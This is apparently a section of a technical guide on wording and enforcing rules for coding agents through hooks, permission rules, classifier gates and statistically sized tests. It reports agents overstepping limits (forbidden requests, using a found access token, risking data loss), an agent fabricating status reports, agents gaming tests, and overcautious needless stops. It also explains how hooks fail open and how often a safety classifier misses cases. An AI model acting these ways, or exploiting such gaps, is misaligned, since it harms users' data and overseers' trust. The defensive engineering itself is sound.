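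> Free up space without losing anything the user can't get back, because this machine holds the only copy of some results. You may delete build output and other files you can regenerate with a command in this repository. Leave anything else in place if changing it could make data unrecoverable, for example by overwriting a file, dropping a table or shortening backup retention. List what you left and how much space it takes.

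This covers every row of the table at the start of the section, including the temporary folder, which the rule doesn't mention. It also avoids the problem with a blanket ban on losing data, because it names something the agent may safely delete. Nobody has tested this wording.

In its general guide, Anthropic calls examples one of the most reliable ways to steer a model's output, and recommends making them diverse so that the model doesn't pick up an unintended pattern. But in its July 2026 advice for newer models, Anthropic says that examples of how to use a tool limited what those models tried. Three examples of deleting files might similarly suggest that a rule is only about files. More varied examples, such as overwriting a file and changing a backup setting, make it clearer that the rule covers more than the listed actions.

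A principle also relies more on the model's judgment. An agent may wrongly assume it can restore a file from a backup that doesn't exist. It may also decide that a benefit outweighs the risk, as the agent in the university laboratory apparently did. Anthropic used strict rules about code comments for older models because the comments were often wrong without them. A small or old model may still do better with an explicit list.

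Vague principles cause problems even for strong models. Anthropic found that when a code review prompt told Opus 4.8 to report only serious problems, the model could find a bug, judge it too minor and leave it out. Anthropic recommends defining the threshold, for instance as any bug that could cause incorrect behavior or a failed test. For the same reason, "data that the user can't get back" is a better threshold than "important data".

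There is little direct evidence on how principles compare with lists. The coding evaluations that Anthropic ran after cutting Claude Code's system prompt might not reveal rare destructive actions, and nobody tested AgentGuard's 15 general rules against the longer list of findings behind them. The main argument for principles is that they can cover actions a list leaves out.

A principle also works well alongside a short list of explicit bans. The principle can cover what nobody foresaw, while the list covers the few actions that would be disastrous or that the agent has already taken. When something new goes wrong, the developer should first check whether the principle already covered it. If it didn't, the principle is too narrow, and widening it will help more than banning one command. If it did, the agent misjudged the case or ignored the rule. Adding an example may help with a misjudgment,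 but an agent that ignored the rule may also ignore a new one.

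## Enforcing a rule outside the prompt

An agent can break a clear rule even when the prompt gives a reason and a sensible alternative. Violations of most rules are a nuisance that someone can fix afterwards, but a single violation of a few, such as a ban on changing production data, can be a disaster. The developer needs to enforce those rules outside the prompt as well as word them well.

Experiments suggest that enforcement works better than a written rule alone and doesn't have to make the agent worse at its task. But it works only for things a program can check or restrict, and a badly designed check blocks legitimate work.

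### Which rules to enforce

A developer should enforce a rule outside the prompt if breaking it does irreversible harm, or if a single violation is too many. These conditions often coincide, but not always. For example, if a company promises its customers that every change to its software has passed a security scan, one unscanned change breaks that promise, even though the company can easily revert the change.

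How often the rule applies also matters. If it applies to 50 tasks a day, even a 1% failure rate means a violation about every two days. That may be fine for a rule about code comments, but not for one about customer data.

The developer then has to determine whether a program can detect a violation. A program can check which file an agent is about to edit or which module a file imports, but not whether somebody still needs an old results file. If a program can't check an important rule, the developer can prevent the harm with a different restriction, such as giving the agent a copy of the data instead of the original.

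*ContextCov* gives some idea of how many ordinary rules a program can check. Its system, which turns instruction files into automatic checks, produced 788 checks from files for 12 Python projects. Only 93 (12%) needed a language model to judge the code. The others were fixed programs that examined commands, code patterns or dependencies between modules. Most projects probably have a larger share of rules that a program can't check, because these instruction files were generated from contribution guides, linter settings and test configurations.

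### Four forms of enforcement

This table runs from the weakest form to the strongest.

| Form | What happens when the agent goes against the rule | Possible escape hatch |
|---|---|---|
| A linter or test that reports back | The change is already made, but the agent sees the error and can fix it. | The error message names the accepted form. |
| A hook that blocks an action | The action doesn't run, and the agent receives the reason. | The reason names a permitted action. |
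| Permission limited to listed actions | Anything not on the list is refused or waits for approval. | A person can approve the action. |
| A tool set without the dangerous tool | The agent has no tool for the action. | Another tool sends a request to a person. |

A linter is a program that looks for unwanted patterns in code without running it. In Claude Code, a hook can run a linter after every edit and send any errors to the model. The edit has already happened by then, so this suits mistakes that are easy to reverse.

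A developer can make the same check stricter by running it when the agent tries to finish. A "Stop" hook in Claude Code keeps the agent working until the check passes, although Anthropic notes that the harness overrides the hook after eight consecutive blocks. If the check is a test suite, the script should also let the agent finish if it reports a faulty test, and should mark that run for a person to review.

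A hook can block an action only if it runs before the action. Claude Code sends the proposed action to the developer's script, which can return a refusal and a reason. Claude Code then blocks the action and passes the reason to the model. If the script returns nothing, the action still goes through the normal permission checks.

A mistake in setting up the hook can leave a rule unenforced. According to Anthropic's hooks reference, Claude Code usually lets the action go ahead if a script is missing, crashes or takes too long. To prevent this, the developer can set the hook's `onFailure` option to `"block"`. The setting is worth testing. The developer can temporarily remove the script and ask the agent to run something harmless, which the harness should refuse. For rules that must always hold, Anthropic recommends the permission system over the filters that decide when a hook runs.

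Claude Code has "deny", "ask" and "allow" permission rules. The harness checks them in that order, so a narrow "allow" rule can't make an exception to a broad "deny" rule. According to Anthropic, the harness enforces these rules regardless of what is in the prompt or CLAUDE.md. A "deny" rule therefore suits an action that is never acceptable, and an "ask" rule, which requires the user's approval, suits one that is sometimes acceptable.

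Filters that list forbidden commands have the same coverage problem as written lists of bans. Where a rule has to hold, the developer should list what the agent may do, or use a sandbox, in which the operating system limits the files and network addresses the agent's commands can reach. Recent versions of Claude Code already work partly this way, starting unattended runs in a mode that refuses any action needing approval unless the developer has arranged for that approval in advance.

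The strongest option is to take the tool away. If a "deny" rule names a whole tool, Claude Code removes that tool from the model's context. This prevents the harm only if none of the agent's other tools can do the same thing.

### Giving a blocked agent another option

Enforcement can leave an agent with no permitted way to finish its task, just as a written prohibition can. Each form of enforcement therefore needs an escape hatch, and the message an agent receives when it is blocked is a good place for one.

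*ContextCov* illustrates this with the Visual Studio Code rule against `npm run compile`. When an agent tries the command, the system blocks it and returns the text of the rule with an instruction to check the output of the project's build task instead. The agent gets this positive instruction when it needs it, so the developer doesn't have to rely on the agent still following a line from the start of the session.

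When an action needs approval, the person can also suggest an alternative in their answer. If a Claude Code user declines an action and adds a comment, the model receives the comment as the reason and continues working. If the user declines without a comment, the turn usually ends. For developers who build their own agents, Anthropic provides a function that receives the actions no rule has decided, and the developer's program can use it to ask a person whether to allow them.

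When a developer removes a tool, they can give the agent a safer one as an escape hatch. For example, a tool that queues payments could replace one that makes them. An agent that is not allowed to change a production database could have a tool that sends a tested migration to the on-call engineer.

### How enforced rules compare with written ones

The most direct comparison is in *ContextCov*, which tested a coding agent running GPT-5.2 on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of real bug reports like those in SWE-bench Verified. Every version of the agent had the project's rules in an AGENTS.md file. The first had only the file. The second also received feedback from ContextCov's checks, with up to five rounds of corrections. In the third, Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed the agent's changes against the file, with the same limit on rounds.

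| | Final changes with no violations | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in the file only | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| Rules in the file and review by a model | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| Rules in the file and automatic checks | 88.3% | 57.3% |

The checks raised compliance by 21 percentage points, and the agent solved slightly more tasks (p = 0.031). The violations that remained with ContextCov all concerned code patterns, such as style, rather than forbidden commands or the project's structure.

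The compliance figures somewhat overstate the system's performance, because the same kind of checks both guided the agent and scored its work. When people reviewed 384 violations that the checks had found in existing code, they agreed with 83% and judged the rest to be false alarms, so some of the agent's corrections probably satisfied a faulty check. The agent with only the file also had no chance to revise its work after feedback.

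For the version with review by a model, the paper reports 151 clean changes and an average of 1.01 violations both when the automatic checks scored it and when the reviewing model did. One of these identical pairs of figures is probably a mistake, so the table is poor evidence that a model's review makes compliance worse.

#### Enforcing a check or only reporting it

An agent that receives feedback has more information than one that doesn't, so *ContextCov* can't show whether making a check binding matters. *EVIACT* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of binding checks from the effect of added information. Its system repairs bugs in stages, with a check between stages. It first limits the agent to the three pieces of code most likely to contain the bug. It then rejects any change that doesn't compile, and runs the full test suite only after the change has passed tests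 for the reported bug.

The researchers also ran a version in which the agent saw the results of the same checks but could proceed regardless. On the 300 SWE-bench Lite tasks, using the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the agent solved 81.0% with enforced checks and 72.7% with advisory ones, a difference of 8.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.7 to 11.1). Without any checks, it solved about 68.3%, so roughly two thirds of the total improvement came from making the checks binding. Enforcement also cut the average cost per task from $0.034 to $0.01.

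Part of the benefit may come from sending the agent back to look for the bug elsewhere when a blocked change keeps failing the tests for that bug. This happened in about 15% of tasks, and the agent then solved 24% of those, which adds about 3.6 points to the overall solve rate (0.15 × 0.24). Refusing each failed change without redirecting the agent might therefore have helped less.

These pass rates show that an agent can have the right information and still use it poorly unless something outside the model enforces the result. They don't measure compliance, and the checks governed the steps of a repair rather than prohibitions such as "don't touch the tests", so they don't indicate how often an agent would break a particular ban.

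#### Guidelines or better tools

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* compares giving a coding agent written guidelines with giving it five additional tools. The researchers ran Gemini 2.5 Flash in two harnesses, smolagents and OpenHands, and measured 11 kinds of failure, such as changing unrelated files, deleting files needlessly and not completing the task. One guideline was to inspect relevant files before acting. The added tools were narrow. For example, one finds where the project uses a function, and another changes only one function at a time.

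| | Average failure rate, smolagents | Average failure rate, OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| No additions | 12.8% | 18.2% |
| Guidelines | 13.0% | 17.0% |
| All five tools | 10.5% | 15.8% |
| Guidelines and tools selected for each task | 6.1% | 12.3% |

The guidelines made little difference on average because they helped in some categories and hurt in others. In smolagents, the agent read the wrong files or missed the right ones in 39.3% of cases, down from 52.2%. But needless deletions rose from 3.3% to 5.0%, and the share of tasks it failed to complete rose from 32.1% to 44.0%. In OpenHands, unnecessary changes to the computer's environment fell from 26.2% to 17.6%, while unwanted changes to existing code rose from 16.9% to 18.6%.

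With all five tools added at once, the agent in smolagents sometimes chose the wrong one, and it failed to complete 52.6% of tasks. To avoid this, the full system, CODE-KIT, has another model select only the guidelines and tools that suit each task. Incomplete tasks then fell to 23.9%, and unwanted changes to existing code fell from 11.9% to 0.3%. Because CODE-KIT changed both the guidelines and the choice of tools, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

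CODE-KIT provides only partial enforcement, since OpenHands kept its general file editor and command line alongside the new tools. The researchers attribute some of the remaining failures to this. It may also explain why the average failure rate fell by only 32% in OpenHands, compared with 52% in smolagents. Developers who add a narrow tool may therefore want to remove the broad one it replaces.

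The researchers also tested Progent, which enforces limits on what an agent may do. In OpenHands it cut unnecessary environment changes from 26.2% to 12.2%, and incomplete tasks fell from 40.1% to 30.1%. They caution that the first figure isn't directly comparable with the others, because Progent blocks such actions outright. But the drop in incomplete tasks suggests that hard limits don't necessarily stop an agent from doing its work.

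#### A rules file and a gate

The experiment in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) comes closest to testing prohibitions, but it is also the least conclusive. Dhuri gave four coding agents small programming projects, with or without a 278-word rules file. Three of the agents also faced situations that encouraged a forbidden action, such as using a destructive administrative command. In most of these situations, the agent's requests to a simulated service passed through a gate, a simple filter with no language model that blocked and logged forbidden requests.

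Agents tried something forbidden in only 3 of 45 runs without the rules file and 2 of 45 with it, and the gate blocked every attempt. All five attempts came from one agent, OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. These numbers are far too small to show whether the file made a difference. The gate's success is unsurprising because Dhuri had programmed it with the exact requests to block.

Dhuri had planned to run the same tests without the gate to measure the file's effect by itself, but an error in the script left the gate on. The only runs without the gate used a neutral file with no relevant rules, and agents made forbidden requests in 7 of those 45 runs.

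The written rules may have had some effect. In all five runs without the file, OpenCode used an access token it had found in the project. With a file that told it not to use such credentials, it tried to use one in only one of five runs, and the gate blocked the attempt. But this was one of many secondary measurements, and five runs is very few.

In one group of tests, the approved route for a task returned a refusal, and the agents stopped and reported it in all 30 runs with the gate. In another group, one agent sent seven forbidden requests before giving up. The gate returned only a notice that it had blocked the request. Including a permitted action in that notice might have prevented some of those attempts, but Dhuri didn't test this.

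Overall, these studies support enforcement, but none of them compared it with the best available wording. The written rules in *ContextCov* and the guidelines in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* were general instructions, not prohibitions rewritten with an alternative and an escape hatch. Better wording might narrow the gap, but it would still rely on the model to comply, while removing a tool does not.

### When a rule needs judgment

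Some dangerous actions, such as deleting an old branch of a project, are acceptable if the user asked for them, so a fixed rule either blocks too much or allows too much. The usual solution is to ask the user for approval, but people are not very good at deciding what to approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic's research vendor replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were working in an unfamiliar test environment and might have been more careful with their own data. Still, an escape hatch that sends requests to a person protects much less if that person sees dozens of them an hour.

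Auto mode passes most of these decisions to a second model, called a classifier, which blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. It checks whether the user authorised the action. A request to "clean up old branches", for instance, doesn't clearly authorise deleting branches that colleagues share.

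If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The agent therefore has a way to continue, and a person sees only the cases it couldn't resolve.

The classifier is outside the agent, but it is still a language model and makes mistakes. In tests, an early version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the missed cases, it identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

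A developer can combine the two approaches. Fixed rules should block the few actions that are never acceptable, and a classifier can handle the many ordinary ones. The user then has to approve only the rare actions that are risky but sometimes legitimate. With so few requests, the user is more likely to read each one properly.

### What enforcement costs

The most obvious drawback is that enforcement can block legitimate work. *ContextCov* deliberately interprets ambiguous rules strictly. Given "Use pnpm", for example, it blocks three other package managers throughout the project, even if the developer meant the rule for one folder. In the project with the most checks (135), the agent solved none of six tasks, compared with three when it had only the written rules. Six tasks are too few to show that the checks caused the drop, but the pattern is worth watching for.

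Wrong blocks are less of a problem if they are rare and the agent can recover. The early version of auto mode's classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, or about one in 250. Long tasks would often fail if each wrong block ended the session, but the agent can try another approach, so a wrong block usually means only one more attempt.

Checks also take time to run and effort to build. The average task in the *ContextCov* experiment took 422 seconds with the checks and 328 without. Meng and colleagues' system needs a project with a working build and reliable tests, and they say that other projects would need extra engineering. Checks can also be set up incorrectly. In Dhuri's experiment, the gate was active in the wrong runs, and Dhuri found the error 18 days later.

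Enforcement is hardest for the many rules that concern intent or quality, such as "write clear code" or "fix the cause of the bug", because no program can fully check them. A developer can enforce something related, such as passing tests, but the agent may satisfy the check without meeting its purpose. Meng and colleagues examined 100 changes that had passed every check and found that 12 fitted the tests without properly fixing the bug. *ContextCov* therefore issues only warnings for rules that require a model's judgment.

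Enforcing a rule also requires the developer to decide exactly what it means. Dhuri's rules file required a special key for any operation a program might retry, so that repeating a request wouldn't repeat its effect. It also required agents to implement exactly what each task asked. Three agents required the key only where the task called for it, but Codex CLI required it more widely. Codex CLI's average score on hidden tests, which never supplied a key, fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it. If Dhuri had enforced Codex CLI's broader reading with an automatic check, the other three agents would have had to require the key more widely too, and they would probably have failed the same tests.

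## Testing a rewritten rule

Published experiments rarely cover a developer's exact rule, model and project, so it makes sense to test a rewritten rule before relying on it. A few dozen runs can reveal a large improvement in compliance, but a small one takes hundreds to detect, and no realistic number can rule out a rare disaster.

### The procedure

Suppose a developer wants to replace "Don't touch the tests" with a rule that tells the agent to fix the code and to report any test it thinks is wrong. The developer can compare the two in five steps:

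1. Collect about 30 tasks that tempt the agent to break the rule, for example by planting a test that contradicts the specification, and about as many ordinary tasks that it can finish within the rules.
2. Run every task with no rule about tests anywhere in the prompt.
3. Run the same tasks with the old wording and with the new one.
4. Use the changed files and the log of commands to determine whether the agent broke the rule.
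5. For each wording, also count the tasks the agent passed and the ordinary tasks on which it stopped without finishing.

A first version can be smaller. OpenAI's *Testing Agent Skills Systematically with Evals* recommends starting with 10 to 20 prompts for a single skill, a packaged set of instructions that an agent loads when needed. It also recommends including a negative control, a similar request that should not trigger the skill. For the rule about tests, a good negative control is a task that explicitly asks the agent to update a test. If the agent refuses, the new wording is too broad.

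Each run should start from a fresh copy of the project, without production passwords. To test a rule about a live database, the developer can give the agent a disposable database that looks real.

The second step works like the withheld-rule runs that Huang and colleagues used to find against-default rules. If the agent leaves the tests alone in every run without the rule, the tasks may not be tempting enough, or this model may not need the rule.

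In the third step, a developer who wants to know what caused an improvement should compare versions that differ in only one way. The rewrite in this example adds both an action and an escape hatch, so the developer would need a third version, with the action but no escape hatch, to separate their effects. A developer who only wants to know whether to switch to the rewrite can skip that version and save a third of the rule-testing runs.

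Everything else should stay the same, including the model, its effort setting, the harness version and the rest of the context file. Alternating between wordings is also better than finishing one before starting the other, in case the provider changes something partway through. Huang and colleagues ran one half of a smaller experiment before the other and note that they can't correct for the order.

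### Scoring the runs

The agent's own report is a poor basis for scoring. Claude Fable 5 fabricated status reports on tasks designed to provoke them, and Anthropic found that telling it to check each progress claim against a tool result nearly eliminated the fabrication. An escape hatch requires the agent to report the problem, so the developer should check the summary to see whether it names the faulty test, and the files to see whether the agent left that test alone.

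The command `codex exec --json` runs a Codex task unattended and prints a record of each event, including the commands the agent ran. OpenAI suggests saving this record and checking it with a short script. Its sample script looks for "npm install" anywhere in a command. A similar search for `--no-verify` would miss the short form `-n`, and it would wrongly flag an agent that only searched the documentation for the option. Checking the result is more reliable, so the developer could also rerun the pre-commit hook on the code the agent committed.

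For the rule about tests, a script can compare the test files before and after the run. That won't catch an agent that writes special code for a test's inputs, so the developer should also try the program on inputs that the agent never saw. Before using any check, it's worth testing it on one run with a known violation and one without.

A person has to read the log to judge some results. For example, Anthropic describes an agent that failed an evaluation as written even though it had found a better solution for the user. That person shouldn't know which wording of the rule a run used, because it could influence borderline decisions.

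The tempting and ordinary tasks need separate scores:

| Task | Good result | Results to count against the wording |
|---|---|---|
| A test is wrong | The agent leaves the test failing and reports it. | It edits the test, writes code to fit it or doesn't report it. |
| All tests are right | The agent finishes the task and leaves the tests unchanged. | It edits a test, fails the task or stops needlessly. |

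The pass rate should come from the developer's own copy of the correct tests, without the planted faulty ones.

Small changes in the pass rate are hard to interpret. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 coding-agent runs on SWE-bench Verified. The pass rate from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they chose, with no change to the model or prompt. If the pass rate drops 3 points after a developer adds a new rule, the rule may therefore have had no effect. Needless stops are easier to interpret, since a developer can read each one and see whether the agent cited the rule.

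### How many runs to do

The number of runs depends mostly on the size of the difference the developer wants to detect. For two wordings with true compliance rates p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of runs for each wording is:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The terms in square brackets measure how much yes-or-no results vary by chance. They are largest when the rates are near 50% and small when an agent almost always or almost never complies. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many runs.

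The number 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the two wordings are equally good, the test will wrongly find a difference about 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so if the difference is as large as the developer assumed, the test will detect it about 80% of the time.

The Claude results from *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* are two very different examples. On Opus 5, the direct command scored 78.0% and the negative wording 70.7%:

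n = 7.84 × (0.1716 + 0.2072) ÷ 0.073² ≈ 560

On Sonnet 5, the rates were 71.6% and 17.3%:

n = 7.84 × (0.2033 + 0.1431) ÷ 0.543² ≈ 10

The Opus 5 difference could still be due to chance, partly because the study ran each wording at most 258 times per model.

The formula is too optimistic for very small samples. With 10 runs per wording, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, would detect the Sonnet 5 difference only about 52% of the time. It needs about 16 runs to reach 80%. These are the approximate requirements for several differences:

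| Compliance rates | Runs per wording |
|---|---|
| 17.3% and 71.6% | 10 by the formula, 16 with Fisher's exact test |
| 60% and 90% | 29 |
| 80% and 90% | 196 |
| 70.7% and 78.0% | 560 |

The developer doesn't know the true rates in advance, but the runs without the rule and a few with the old wording give a rough starting point for p₁. The developer should base p₂ on the smallest improvement that would justify switching, rather than the improvement they hope for. They should also set the number of runs beforehand, because stopping as soon as the results look significant produces more false findings.

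Testing several wordings also increases the risk of a false finding. Four wordings make six pairs, and six independent comparisons at the 5% level would have about a 26% chance of producing at least one false finding (1 − 0.95⁶). *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, corrects for all the comparisons, including any a user might prefer to leave out. A small team is usually better off testing one serious candidate against the current rule.

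### Repeated runs and new tasks

The formula assumes independent runs, but runs of the same task tend to have similar results. If a task's faulty test is very obvious, the agent may report it every time, and the tenth run adds little to what the first nine showed. A common approximation is:

effective runs = total runs ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × r]

Here m is the number of runs per task, and r is the correlation between runs of the same task, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. Huang and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.6 between rounds for the same model and task. Their scores combined many rules, so this is only a rough guide for a single rule, but it shows how much the choice of tasks can matter:

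| How the developer uses 30 runs | Effective runs if r = 0.6 |
|---|---|
| 30 tasks, once each | 30 |
| 10 tasks, 3 times each | 14 |
| 3 tasks, 10 times each | 5 |
| 1 task, 30 times | 1.6 |

Repeating a task is still useful when new tasks are hard to write, and it shows how consistent the agent is. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, a model's score on the same task varied by an average of 15.6 percentage points across three rounds, so one run is weak evidence of how well an agent performs on an individual task.

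Using the same tasks for both wordings recovers some of the lost precision, because a difficult task is usually difficult with either wording. The developer should compare each task's compliance rate under the two wordings. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) likewise recommends averaging each task's runs instead of treating every run as a separate observation. Even then, ten runs of one task can't show whether the new wording would help on other tasks.

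To estimate the margin of error, the developer can draw tasks at random from the set, allowing repeats and keeping all runs of each task together. They then recalculate the difference between wordings and repeat both steps several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is an approximate confidence interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions this way. It cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small, which makes their confidence intervals too narrow by the same proportion.

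The same paper compares two samples from one unchanged model to see how much they differ by chance. A developer can do this by running two batches of tests with the old wording. If those batches differ by 15 points, a 15-point gain for the new wording isn't convincing.

### When the agent never breaks the rule

A test may find no violations at all, which is encouraging but easy to overrate. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that would produce it 5% of the time:

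(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no violations in 30 runs, the true rate could still be about 10%. With none in 300, it could be about 1%. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a violation.

The limit is weaker still if the runs repeat only a few tasks. Even 300 clean runs of routine work are little evidence of what the agent does when it can succeed only by running a forbidden command. Tasks where breaking the rule would help the agent succeed are a harder test, though their violation rate won't match the rate in ordinary use.

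The rule of three also applies to needless stops. An agent that finishes all 10 ordinary tasks might still stop needlessly on up to 26% of such tasks (the exact limit), so the procedure needs about as many ordinary tasks as tempting ones.

### What a small team can find out

With about 30 varied tasks of each kind, a small team can find out whether the agent often breaks the rule when it hasn't been given the rule, and whether the new wording fixes most violations. The team can also see whether the agent uses the escape hatch and whether needless stops have become common. At the $0.16 per run that Dai and Wang paid for a small model, running 60 tasks under three conditions would cost about $29, and larger models or longer tasks would cost more.

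Teams usually can't detect a 7-point difference. At the same price per run, 1,120 runs would cost only about $180, but few teams can write several hundred different tasks that test one rule. If two wordings perform about equally well in 30 runs, the team can keep the one its developers find clearer. A small test also can't establish that a disastrous action is rare enough, so a rule against such an action still needs enforcement.

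### Retesting after a model or harness change

A test result applies only to the model and harness tested. The best wording differed between models in the experiment with the comment rule, so a team that changes models may need different wording.

Changing the model can also change the instructions around the rule. Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting* reports, based on captured Claude Code prompts, that Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 receive a system prompt about 70% shorter than the full version Sonnet 5 gets. A rule that worked with the longer prompt may have depended on something in it.

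Instructions written for an earlier model can make a newer one overreact. Anthropic warns that forceful wording meant to get older models to use a tool can make Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 use it too often. It suggests replacing "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." with "Use this tool when...". On Claude Opus 5, old instructions to verify work can cause excessive checking, so Anthropic recommends removing them. It also says skills written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5 and can make its work worse.

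Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, reports that lists of things not to do can make the latest models' results worse. Developers can check whether their own list does this by running ordinary tasks with and without it.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* also strongly recommends reviewing AGENTS.md files and skills, and describes GPT-6 Astra as more sensitive to them than earlier models. Unclear or conflicting instructions can make Astra pause and leave work unfinished. It is also more likely to ask questions where earlier models made assumptions. An escape hatch written for a model that doesn't stop when it should could therefore make Astra stop too often, and the ordinary tasks in the test set would show this.

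If the new model stops too often, OpenAI suggests asking it to name the skill file responsible and quote the relevant instruction. The model's answer may be wrong, so the developer should check it by removing the instruction and rerunning the task.

The developer should again begin the retest without the rule, since the new model may no longer do what the rule forbids. If it doesn't, and a violation would be easy to undo, the developer can delete the rule. Otherwise, running the saved tasks will show whether the current wording still works, and a full comparison is necessary only if the results have clearly changed. The developer should add tasks between retests, and every violation or needless stop in real work is a good candidate.
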